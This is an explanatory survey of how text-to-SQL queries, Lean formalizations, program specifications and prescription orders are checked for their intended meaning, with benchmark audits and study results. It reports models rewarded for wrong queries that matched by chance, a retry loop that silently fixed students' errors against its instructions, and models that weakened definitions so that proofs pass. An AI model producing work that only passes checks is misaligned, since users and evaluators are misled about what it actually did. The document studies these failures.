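Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, had language models generate a test database from the question and the table structure, without showing them the reference query. A system's query had to return the same results as the reference query on both the original database and the new one. On BIRD, a larger benchmark built on realistic databases, this requirement lowered five systems' scores by 5.5 to 9.1 points. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, which imitates business databases, GPT 5.4's score fell from 40% to about 26% in the harshest version of the test.

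### Searching for a difference

No number of test databases can prove that two queries always agree. Two queries *q* and *g* are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database *w*:

$$\forall w:\; q(w)=g(w)$$

No program can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two always return the same results. But a program can determine whether they return different results on any database with at most, say, five rows per table. It translates the queries into logic and passes the result to a solver, which covers all possible values in those rows at once.

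In the example, let *O* mean that a patient is over 65, *W* that the patient takes warfarin and *A* that the patient takes aspirin. The two conditions are

$$O\land(W\lor A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W\lor(A\land O)$$

Every patient who satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second, but a warfarin patient aged 65 or younger (*W* true, *O* false) satisfies only the second. A solver can therefore find a difference with a single row containing such a patient, even if the test data has none.

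*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of search to ten systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. When a system's query passed the official test, the program looked for a small database on which that query and the reference query gave different results, then ran both to confirm the difference. It found most differences within seconds. Scores fell by 10 to 14 points, and the order of the leading systems changed.

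| System | Execution accuracy | Score after the search | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1 | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | 3 | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | 4 | 2 |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.2% | 58.0% | 5 | 3 |

These lower scores may still be too high, because the program accepts any query it can't analyze. It could analyze about 95% of the BIRD queries but only 51% of GPT-5's queries for Spider 2.0, where the score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%. The limit on table size can also lead the program to accept wrong queries. If one query lists drugs taken by more than five patients and another lists those taken by more than six, their results differ only when a drug has exactly six patients, and a search limited to five rows can't find that case. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*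 (2026) points out that a finite test does not provide an unlimited guarantee, even when it uses a solver.

The search can also mark a correct query as wrong, because it may find a difference on a database that no hospital could have, as with the basketball scores. A later version, SpotIt+, lets users specify constraints that rule out impossible data.

The larger problem is that a difference between two queries does not show which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues read a sample of 50 cases where the query from CSC-SQL (32B) differed from the reference. The system's query was wrong in 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in another 10%. In more than half, the reference was wrong. The system lost credit for 207 queries, so if the sample is typical, only about 54 of them were its mistakes. Counting only those against it would lower its score by about 3.5 points instead of 13.5.

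On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference in the search. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the reference faulty in 31 of these cases, the question ambiguous in three, and the systems wrong in two.

### When the reference is valid but wrong

Each of these measures treats the reference query as what the question meant, but a person wrote that query, and it can also be valid but wrong. Suppose the hospital's table also keeps prescriptions that have ended. The reference query for warfarin and aspirin then returns people who stopped taking the drugs years ago. A system that excludes them gives the doctor a better list, but the test marks it wrong.

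*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports annotation errors in 263 of the 498 distinct examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. It also reports errors in 76 (62.8%) of all 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with a public reference query. The paper sorts the errors into four patterns, and one example can show several.

| Pattern | Example | Share of faulty examples, BIRD Mini-Dev | Share of faulty examples, Spider 2.0-Snow |
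|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | Latitude and longitude swapped | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| The query does not fit the data | Lap times sorted as text | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| The annotator lacked knowledge of the field | "K-12" taken to mean grades 1 to 12 | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| The question is ambiguous | Two tables have a column for diagnosis | 29.7% | 23.7% |

The swapped coordinates come from a question about the weather within 5 kilometers of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database function takes the longitude first, but the annotator put the latitude first, so the reference query looks up the weather in northwestern Ukraine. A range check would not catch the error, because both numbers are valid in either position.

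In the "K-12" example, the question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. BIRD supplies hints about the data with each question, and the hint here wrongly says that grades 1 through 12 means K-12. The reference query follows the hint and uses a column called "Enrollment (K-12)", which also counts kindergarten. A system that follows the question instead of the hint could be marked wrong if including kindergarten changes which school comes first.

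The lap-time example, which resembles the missing brackets, involves finding the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores times as text, so "11:00" sorts before "2:05" because the first characters are compared first. The reference query sorts the times this way and still gets the right answer, because no lap in the original data lasted ten minutes or more. To expose the error, Jin and Zhu's team added a driver with a lap of just over eleven minutes.

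### New scores for sixteen systems

To see how much these errors affect the rankings, the same team drew 100 random examples from BIRD's development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 that had errors. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions.

| System | Original score | Corrected score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2 | 11 |
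| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14 | 5 |

The rise of CHESS from 62% to 81% is too large to dismiss as chance. It also doesn't depend on clearer questions, since CHESS scored 80% when the team corrected only the reference queries. In 12 cases, a corrected reference alone changed its answer from wrong to right, and 11 of those answers matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the annotator had forgotten an instruction to count each item only once.

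Rank changes in the middle of the table are less meaningful. With 100 questions, each question is worth one point, and only two points separate eighth place from thirteenth in the corrected ranking. GSR fell nine places even though its score went up. A company choosing between systems should therefore give more weight to changes in score than to changes in rank.

The two systems that scored lowest after the correction had scored higher before it. One of them, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two questions because it had made the same counting mistake as the annotator, so its wrong answers had originally been marked correct.

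### An agent that checks the reference

Jin and Zhu's team found many of the errors with a reviewing agent called SAR-Agent. It reads the question, the hints, the table descriptions and the reference query. Then it runs small queries to test one assumption at a time. It keeps each result in memory and ends with a report that explains any error and suggests a correction. Experts checked every error it reported.

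In one example, an agent was asked what percentage of the cards without a "power" value in a trading card database are available in French. It found 31,053 cards without power. It then joined them with the table of translations, as the reference query does, and got 128,569 rows, because a card appears once for every language. The agent counted 14,892 cards with a French translation and divided by the number of cards, which gave 48.0%. The reference query, whose answer was 13.0%, divided by the number of card-and-language pairs.

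The experts confirmed 228 of the 274 errors that the agent reported in BIRD Mini-Dev, a precision of 83%. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they confirmed 70 of 79, or 89%. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, the measure used for the hospital queries. With OpenAI's o3 model, a review cost an average of $0.44 for each BIRD example and $1.11 for each of the more complicated Spider 2.0 examples.

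Estimates of how many errors the agent misses differ widely. It found 138 of the 161 errors (86%) that experts at the company Arcwise had reported earlier. But when Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, used the same kind of agent on examples from BIRD's training set, it found only 24.5% of the errors, with a precision of 90.6%. In their procedure, an expert worked through a detailed checklist before reading the agent's report, and a second expert then checked the work. More careful experts probably find subtler errors, which makes the agent's share look smaller. The 24.5% is a better guide to how many errors would remain if a team relied on the agent alone.

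### How many references are still wrong

In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random examples from BIRD's development set by hand and found 68 errors. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version of the set in November 2025, but it left 47 of those errors unchanged.

To estimate the rate for the whole set, Zhou and colleagues had four language models write their own query for each question. Their program then combined the models' disagreements with the reference, and several other signs of trouble, into a verdict. It flagged 37.2% of the updated set. On the hand-checked sample, it had flagged 86% of the wrong references and 9% of the sound ones. The estimated true rate corrects for both kinds of mistake:

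$$\frac{0.372-0.09}{0.86-0.09}\approx 0.37$$

The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the estimate stays at about 37% (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). The estimate for the older Spider benchmark is 27%.

Other audits of BIRD have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently. Jin and Zhu's team, for example, counted ambiguous questions as errors. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate effort that revised 412 of the development examples, or about 27%. Even trained reviewers disagree about individual cases. The two who checked the examples for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them, and their supervisors settled the rest.

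With this many doubtful references, small differences between systems' scores are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues calculated that two systems' scores on the development set must differ by about 5.1 points before the difference is reliable. By that standard, the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20. They acknowledge that the threshold is cautious, since similar systems would tend to gain or lose on the same corrections.

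The best reported scores on BIRD are above 80%, which seems too high if 37% of the references are wrong. Scores can be this high partly because a wrong reference can still return the right answer on the test database, as the lap-time query did. Systems can also learn the annotators' habits, and Zhu and Choi's experiments show how.

### What wrong references teach a model

Developers often train a text-to-SQL model by rewarding it whenever its query returns the same result as the reference query, so the model can be rewarded for a wrong query that happens to return the right result. Zhu and Choi used an equivalence checker to examine the rewarded queries during one training run. On average, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference, and the share did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the model's query averaged the prices of the items a customer had ordered,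 while the reference averaged the customer's order totals. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

To fix this, they gave such queries 0.8 of the full reward. They did not withhold it entirely because the checker sometimes times out or is given SQL it can't handle.

The reference queries themselves mattered more. Experts corrected about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and found at least one error in 61% of them. One question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query looked for more than 10. Training the Kimi-K2.6 model on BIRD's original examples lowered its accuracy by 5 to 7 points compared with no extra training. Training it on the corrected examples, though there were only about a quarter as many, raised its accuracy by 5 to 7 points. In a separate comparison, a model trained on uncorrected data removed duplicates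 in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

With both improvements and some extra rewards for following the hints, the model scored 93.0% on a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev when it chose the most common answer from 16 attempts. That matches the human score of 92.96%, although the people answered a different set of BIRD questions. The test still compares results on only one database, so a few of the queries marked correct may have returned the right result by coincidence. Zhu and Choi attributed 69% of the model's failures to ambiguous questions that it had interpreted reasonably.

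*NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends giving each question several acceptable reference queries, as Zhong and colleagues had suggested in 2020. That would help with ambiguous questions and harmless extra columns, but not with the swapped coordinates unless someone noticed the mistake.

### Questions with no reference

A doctor who asks a new question has no reference query to compare with. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that execution accuracy can't be computed for any live system unless someone writes a reference query for every question. A hospital can still test a system before using it, but public benchmarks are a poor guide to how it will do on the hospital's own data. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply on company databases, where queries are more complicated, several columns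 have the same name, and some terms are local, such as MIT's "J-term", a one-month term in January.

Their tool helps organizations build private tests from queries that staff have already written. A language model drafts several descriptions of each logged query, and an expert picks one and edits it. This is quicker than writing queries from scratch, and the resulting question should match its query. But the method can't recover what the query's author wanted. If someone forgot the brackets in the warfarin query, an accurate description of it would be "all patients on warfarin, and patients over 65 on aspirin". That description and the query would make a fair test question, but nobody would learn that the query was a mistake.

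*Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* instead has an organization approve a definition once and check many queries against it. A hospital could define a current prescription, and a program could then reject any query that included prescriptions that had ended. But the definition would not show whether the doctor wanted an age limit on warfarin.

An equivalence checker could help even without a reference query if the system produced two candidate queries for the same question. The checker could find the smallest table on which the two return different results. For the doctor's request, that table would have one row, and the doctor could say whether a 54-year-old on warfarin belongs on the list.

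## How do you check the meaning of a formal statement that compiles?

A doctor can tell from one row of a table whether that patient belongs on a list. But a mathematical theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so checking a few can't settle what it means. Researchers who translate mathematics for computers have had to find other methods, some of which also work for programs.

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. The formal language is usually Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Compiling a statement in Lean confirms that it is well formed. If the statement comes with a proof, a small program called the kernel then checks that the proof establishes the statement. Neither step shows whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

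Suppose a textbook states that if the square of a whole number is even, then the number is even. The first line below is a correct translation, with the assumption in the second pair of brackets and the conclusion after the last colon. The second line reverses the implication:

`theorem even_root (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n^2)) : Even n`

`theorem even_root (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n^2)`

Both lines compile and both theorems are true, so Lean accepts a correct proof of either one. The reversed version is easier to prove.

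A translation that has lost an assumption can also compile. For example, "if *a* < *b* and *c* is positive, then *ac* < *bc*" is false without the condition on *c*, because multiplying by −1 reverses the inequality. Lean would compile the shorter statement, but nobody could prove it. Trying to prove a translation can therefore reveal that it is false, but not that it is a true statement with a different meaning from the original.

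### Defects in published problems

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems. The audit's programs checked about 10,000 problems, including problems from several versions of the same sets, and produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the programs could certify the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so such a theorem is easy to prove and has no content.

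Some defects come from Lean's conventions. For the natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. A formula copied symbol for symbol from a textbook can therefore compile but have a different meaning.

One of the audit's examples shows how hard these judgments can be. A textbook exercise concerns a finite-dimensional vector space, but the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses. The Lean version therefore differs from the text, but a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

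### Retrying until it compiles

Many systems return Lean's error messages to the model and let it try again. This does more to help statements compile than to help them match the intended meaning. In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to state and prove 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level. Adding search and compilation tools raised the share of outputs that compiled from 20.2% to 61.8%. The share that compiled and matched the intended theorem rose only from 2.8% to 11.2%.

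Retrying after a failed compile can also change a statement's meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Some of the students' mistakes prevented the Lean version from compiling, so the retry loop fixed them, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". It defeats the purpose of the translation, because the student won't learn about the error.

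### Five measures against two experts

To compare measures of faithfulness, Han and colleagues had two mathematicians judge the compiled outputs of six system configurations. The published rates imply that the mathematicians accepted 43 of 242 outputs.

| Measure | Faithful statements accepted (of 43) | Unfaithful statements accepted (of 199) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output compiles | 43 | 199 | 17.8% |
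| Its wording overlaps with a reference | 29 | 95 | 55.0% |
| Majority vote of three model judges | 4 | 13 | 78.5% |
| Lean proves it equivalent to a reference | 8 | 12 | 80.6% |
| It passes tests of its consequences | 40 | 0 | 98.8% |

As a baseline, a program that rejected every statement would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time, more often than every measure except the last. The model judges may have done badly partly because their instructions also required them to approve the proof.

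Proof of equivalence can reject a faithful statement because the program can't prove it equivalent to the reference, which is likely when the two are formulated differently. It also compares only the final theorem, so it can miss an error in a definition. For one problem about "projective" maps in geometry, two Claude models defined "projective" to mean "proper", a weaker property. They then proved that every projective map is proper, which was true by their definition.

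The compile rate is less misleading for short problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, the compile rate averaged only 2.1 points above the strictest measure across 16 models. But ProofNet has been public since 2023, so some models may have seen its reference answers.

### Testing a statement by its consequences

The most accurate measure in the table starts from the intended theorem *T*, written in Lean. A language model drafts a set of smaller statements, which Han and colleagues call shadows, and experts review them. Each shadow has to follow from *T*, and together they have to give *T* back:

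$$T\Rightarrow S_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad S_1\land\dots\land S_n\Rightarrow T$$

A new statement passes if Lean can derive every shadow from the statement (the forward checks) and the statement from all the shadows together (the backward check).

Suppose the theorem is that every whole number divisible by 6 is even and divisible by 3. Its two shadows are that such numbers are even and that they are divisible by 3. A translation that omits "divisible by 3" implies only the first shadow. A translation restricted to positive numbers implies neither, because the shadows also cover zero. A translation that adds an extra conclusion implies both shadows but can't be derived from them.

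Any true theorem logically implies any other, so implication alone doesn't show that two theorems mean the same thing. The checks are informative because Lean runs short proofs prepared in advance, and the forward proofs must use the submitted theorem. A failed check therefore doesn't conclusively show that the meaning differs. The measure rejected three faithful statements because they named their definitions differently from the reference.

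When Opus 4.8 used the extra tools, 110 of its outputs compiled. Of these, 20 passed the checks in both directions, 20 passed only the backward check, 5 passed only the forward checks, and 65 passed neither. Passing only the backward check usually means the statement is too weak. In one such case, the model replaced complex numbers with real ones.

One output failed both ways. It concerned Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a quadrilateral inscribed in a circle. The model introduced a number *K* and assumed it equaled an expression for the areas of two triangles. It then correctly proved a formula for *K*, but the theorem did not include the area of a quadrilateral.

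The method needs a reference theorem, and preparing the checks took about ten minutes per problem. The reference can also be wrong. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem after finding an error in its reference statement.

### Judgment without a reference

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested a method that needs no reference. A statement passes if it compiles and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rate its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On 59 randomly chosen cases, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times (91.5%). Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 75.9% to 91.1% of the time, so the rule did about as well as another person would have.

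Zhang and colleagues' own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced statements that compiled for 87.2% of 227 university-level theorems, but only 57.7% also passed the check of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections and judged the other 13 statements faithful.

Newer models make far fewer errors, so most of the apparent errors come from the judge. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of the compiled translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review found real errors in only 4. That is under 1% of the 454 translations the two models attempted, though GPT-5.2 may have missed other errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in the review, which included its own translations. But proofs in Lean gave some independent support by showing that nine pairs of statements with different grades were equivalent.

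Judges are less reliable on harder material. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other items from 103 graduate textbooks in *MathAtlas*. To test judges, they labeled 200 compiled translations as faithful or not. GPT-5.2, with a prompt tuned on examples from the same collection, agreed with the labels on 86% of definitions and 80% of statements. A smaller specialized judge scored 84.4% on an older test but only 56% on these statements, which is little better than guessing if the labels are roughly balanced.

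For their main results, Patel and colleagues used a cheaper judge that assessed 75% of the statements correctly. It rated the system whose statements compiled most often (27.3%) correct on only 2.3% of all items, and another system, whose statements compiled 19.0% of the time, correct on 9.8%. The judge's error rate makes the exact figures uncertain, but choosing a system by compile rate would clearly be risky.

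Lean proofs can also supplement a judge. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding the first error in a written proof. The system counts a successful Lean proof only to the extent that a model has judged the Lean statement faithful. It located the first error, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% for a model judging the proofs directly. Some of the gain may come from splitting the proofs into smaller steps.

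### Matching each phrase with a piece of code

A verdict on a whole statement doesn't show where the error is. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts link each phrase of the original text to the Lean code that expresses it. The experts labeled each link faithful or unfaithful and marked phrases that had no counterpart. Across 460 statements, they labeled 750 of 4,982 links unfaithful.

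In one example, a textbook theorem applies to vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version in ProofNet covers only the complex case. The book defines its symbol for the numbers in an earlier passage, so a reviewer who sees only the theorem can't tell that the real case is missing.

When judging whether a whole statement was faithful, GPT-6 Astra had an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Someone who fixed only the defects it reported would often leave another in place.

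Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items, leaving 85 statements that could be faithful or unfaithful depending on what the book had said. Astra identified only 28.2% of them as undecidable. When given either version of the missing text, it almost always judged the statement correctly, so its main difficulty was detecting that information was missing.

In large projects, the relevant condition may be several definitions away from the theorem. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 main results from OpenAI's published mathematics. One manuscript claims that a two-dimensional object with certain properties exists, but the Lean theorem doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional. OpenAI's notes disclose this omission, yet a reviewing agent with access to the whole project reported that the theorem matched the claim.

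The Lean theorem in that case is a single line that refers to a definition called `MainStatement`. Shen and colleagues' software followed the references from there and found that only 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations affected what the theorem meant, few enough for a person to read in full.

### Specifications for programs

A program's specification often includes a postcondition, a condition that every output must meet. In languages such as Dafny, a verifier can prove that a program always meets its postcondition. Lahiri distinguishes writing specifications from autoformalization because a theorem in a book is complete, while a request for a program usually leaves things out.

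A postcondition can be wrong in two directions. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) defines them using the set *O*(*i*) of outputs the user would accept for an input *i*. A postcondition φ is sound if it accepts all of these outputs, and complete if it rejects everything else:

$$\text{sound: } \forall i,\ \forall o\in O(i),\ \varphi(i,o)\qquad\quad \text{complete: } \forall i,\ \forall o\notin O(i),\ \neg\varphi(i,o)$$

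A specification is sound if it accepts every correct output and complete if it rejects every wrong one. (These terms have a different meaning for constrained decoders.) You can test soundness with known correct examples, but completeness is harder to test because there are usually infinitely many wrong outputs. The postcondition `ensures true` is sound because it accepts every output, but this also means that any program satisfies it, including a wrong one.

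Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested the completeness of specifications by altering correct outputs and measuring the share that each specification rejected. One problem asked for a program to find the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Human reviewers had given this specification their top rating, "strong".

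For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4, 5. The table shows five altered outputs. The single-element ones are Lahiri's, and the other two are added here for illustration.

| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4, 5, 7 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
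| 5 | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification rejects three of the five, for a score of 0.6, the same score Lahiri reports. It requires that if an element is in the result, then it is in both lists, but it doesn't require the reverse, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Changing "if" to "if and only if" corrects this. A hospital could make the same mistake with a rule that every drug on a medication list must be one the patient takes, because a blank list satisfies that rule.

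Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the collection's 153 specifications. Its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' ratings, but it showed that at least three specifications the reviewers had rated strong were too weak. One was supposed to accept only the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it also accepted any larger number.

The score depends on which alterations the tester tries. Random changes may miss the mistakes people make, so *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) instead requires the verifier to prove the expected output from the specification, without using the program. A successful proof rules out every wrong output for that input at once. But the test has to allow for other right answers, such as 5, 4 in the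 example above.

A verifier's failure to complete a proof can also be mistaken for a specification catching a wrong program. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a measure that alters the program instead of its output and counts how many altered programs fail verification. An empty specification rules out no program, yet it scored 0.09 because the verifier could not complete an unrelated proof about one altered program.

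### Where the tests come from

All of these tests depend on an earlier reading of what the user wanted. If that reading comes from the thing under test, the test may repeat its mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Among the specifications that accepted the faulty program, more had copied its error than were too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 had copied the error and 12 were too weak in one setting, and the counts were 21 and 13 in another.

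Two translations of the same text provide better evidence if they are made independently. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the entry criteria for clinical trials into a specification while another wrote a program to meet it. When both received the same list of extracted facts, verification succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When two copies of the same model each read the original text, they agreed on only 54 of 91 documents. In about a quarter of the documents, they extracted incompatible limits for the same quantity. Some of the disagreement came from their instructions, because one copy was told to translate literally and the other to infer unstated limits. Two copies can also agree on the same misreading.

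Tests written by people can be wrong too. In the collection Lahiri examined, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so the tool reported a fault in a specification that reviewers had rightly approved. In the earlier example of removing duplicates from a list, which is also in the collection, GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each number. The tool rejected it because the test cases were written for the other reading. That verdict would have been wrong for a user who wanted one copy of each.

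## Can facts about the case reveal an order that breaks no rule?

A doctor ordering metoclopramide for nausea may pick metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, because the names are close together in a menu. The dose may be normal and the patient may have no allergies, so no rule stops the order. But if the patient's record shows neither high blood pressure nor heart disease, that suggests a mistake. Software can check whether the drug fits any of the patient's recorded problems, or estimate how often doctors place such an order for similar patients.

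### Alerts about a missing diagnosis

*Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry of Medication* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) studied alerts at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago. The hospital had introduced them to keep patients' problem lists (their recorded diagnoses) up to date. If a doctor ordered the diabetes drug metformin for a patient whose list didn't include diabetes, an alert suggested diagnoses that would explain the drug. The doctor could add one to the list, click OK to ignore the alert, or cancel the order.

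Galanter and colleagues searched nearly six years of these alerts for cases in which one had interrupted a mix-up. A case had to meet four conditions:

1. An alert appeared, and the prescriber did not complete the order.
2. Within five minutes, the same prescriber ordered another drug for the same patient.
3. The two drug names were similar in spelling and sound.
4. Two clinicians read the chart separately, and neither found a plausible reason for the first drug.

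There were 127,458 alerts, and prescribers abandoned 2,410 of the orders. Of these, 731 met the first three conditions and 176 met all four, or one intercepted error for every 724 alerts. In 100 of the 176 cases, the prescriber wanted the nasal form of the steroid fluticasone but had chosen another form. Without that pair of forms, the rate falls to about one in 1,600. In one case, a prescriber abandoned an order for levothyroxine and then ordered levofloxacin, an antibiotic.

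Some of these prescribers might have noticed the mistake without an alert. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) compared two health systems before and after they introduced similar alerts. Prescribers abandoned an order and chose a similar-sounding drug 280 times per 100,000 eligible orders before the alerts and 373 times after. The rate without alerts was therefore already three-quarters of the rate with them.

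The increase of 93 amounts to about one extra switch per 1,075 eligible orders. In the Chicago study, chart review confirmed only 24% of the 731 switches as corrected errors. If the same share applied here, the alerts would have prevented about one mix-up per 4,500 eligible orders. The true rate may be higher, because Lambert's program filtered out some false positives before counting.

The alerts had a much larger effect on the problem lists. Clinicians added 65,325 diagnoses per 100,000 eligible orders, up from 19,873. Chart reviews found that 88% of the added diagnoses were accurate at one health system and 90% at the other. The inaccurate ones could make errors harder to detect. A doctor who has picked the wrong drug may click a suggested diagnosis just to get past the alert. The record will then support the wrong order, and the alert may not appear the next time.

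### Starting with the diagnosis

A doctor could instead give the reason before choosing a drug. Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, tested software that works this way. The doctor selects a diagnosis, and the software lists recommended drugs, alternatives, and drugs to avoid for that patient. Once the doctor picks a drug, the software fills in a suggested dose and frequency.

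Thirty-two clinicians each treated four imaginary patients with the prototype and four with the commercial system they normally used. Two pharmacists, who did not know which system had produced each order, found errors in 7 of the 128 cases completed with the prototype (5.5%) and 38 of the 128 completed with a commercial system (29.7%). The prototype was also faster, averaging 1.8 minutes per case, compared with 3.4 and 2.9 minutes for the two commercial systems.

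The prototype had an advantage in the comparison because its designers had tailored its recommendations to the test patients. A real product would have to give equally good advice for thousands of conditions.

The study also provides little evidence about orders that doctors did not mean to place. Two cases were designed to provoke mix-ups between similar drug names, such as hydroxyzine, which treats itching, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. Clinicians made one such error with the prototype and three with the commercial systems, too few to show a difference. Most of the other errors were wrong doses, frequencies or durations, or a missing drug in a combination. Clinicians had to work out more of the treatment themselves with the commercial systems, so they may have intended many of these orders.

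### How unusual is the order?

Outlier detection doesn't need a list of which drugs treat which conditions. As Saria, Butte and Sheikh (2018), in *Better medicine through machine learning*, explain, the software uses past records to estimate how likely an event is in a given context, and flags the event if its probability is very small. For a prescription, the test is

$$P(\text{order}\mid\text{patient})<\tau$$

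where τ is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the records include 10,000 patients similar to the one in front of the doctor, all taking levothyroxine. Of these, 4,000 take 100 micrograms, 3,000 take 50 and 4 take 300. The estimated probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0004. With a threshold of 0.001, the software flags an order for 300 micrograms, even if nobody has written a rule against it, and accepts the other two.

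The method assumes that unusual orders are more likely to be mistakes. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, an early paper on the idea, calls this a conjecture.

*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues, 2021) describes one version. For each of 21 drugs, a program learned a boundary around the usual combinations of age, weight and daily dose at a Japanese hospital. It flagged a prescription of 250 micrograms of levothyroxine a day for a one-year-old, nearly four times the maximum for a child of that size. It also flagged 27 of the 31 real overdoses and underdoses that pharmacists had already caught.

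To get more test cases, Nagata and colleagues changed the doses in real prescriptions to twice the maximum or a tenth of the minimum. They treated unaltered doses between the minimum and maximum as normal. By that definition, 100 micrograms of levothyroxine would usually count as normal for an adult even if the doctor had meant 50, so the program would have scored better by accepting the mistake.

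### Accurate alerts and missed errors

The best-known commercial system of this kind is MedAware, from Israel. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya, 2017) applied it to the records of 747,985 outpatients, and it generated 15,693 alerts. Reviewers read 300 of the charts and judged about three-quarters of the alerts valid. According to Saria and colleagues, three-quarters of the valid alerts were also clinically useful, or about 56% of all the alerts reviewed.

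A later study tested MedAware on a working hospital ward for 16 months. Nagata and colleagues report that it analyzed 78,017 prescriptions and generated 282 alerts, after which doctors stopped or changed 135 orders (48% of the alerts). The study's own abstract, in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019), gives 43%. According to the abstract, 60% of the alerts came after staff had dispensed the drug, because the patient's condition had changed, so those orders may have been right when the doctor placed them. The other alerts, about 113 or one for every 690 prescriptions, could have concerned a mistake in the original order.

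Outlier detection finds problems that rules miss. *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* evaluated MedAware at two Boston medical centers and found that the existing alert system would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

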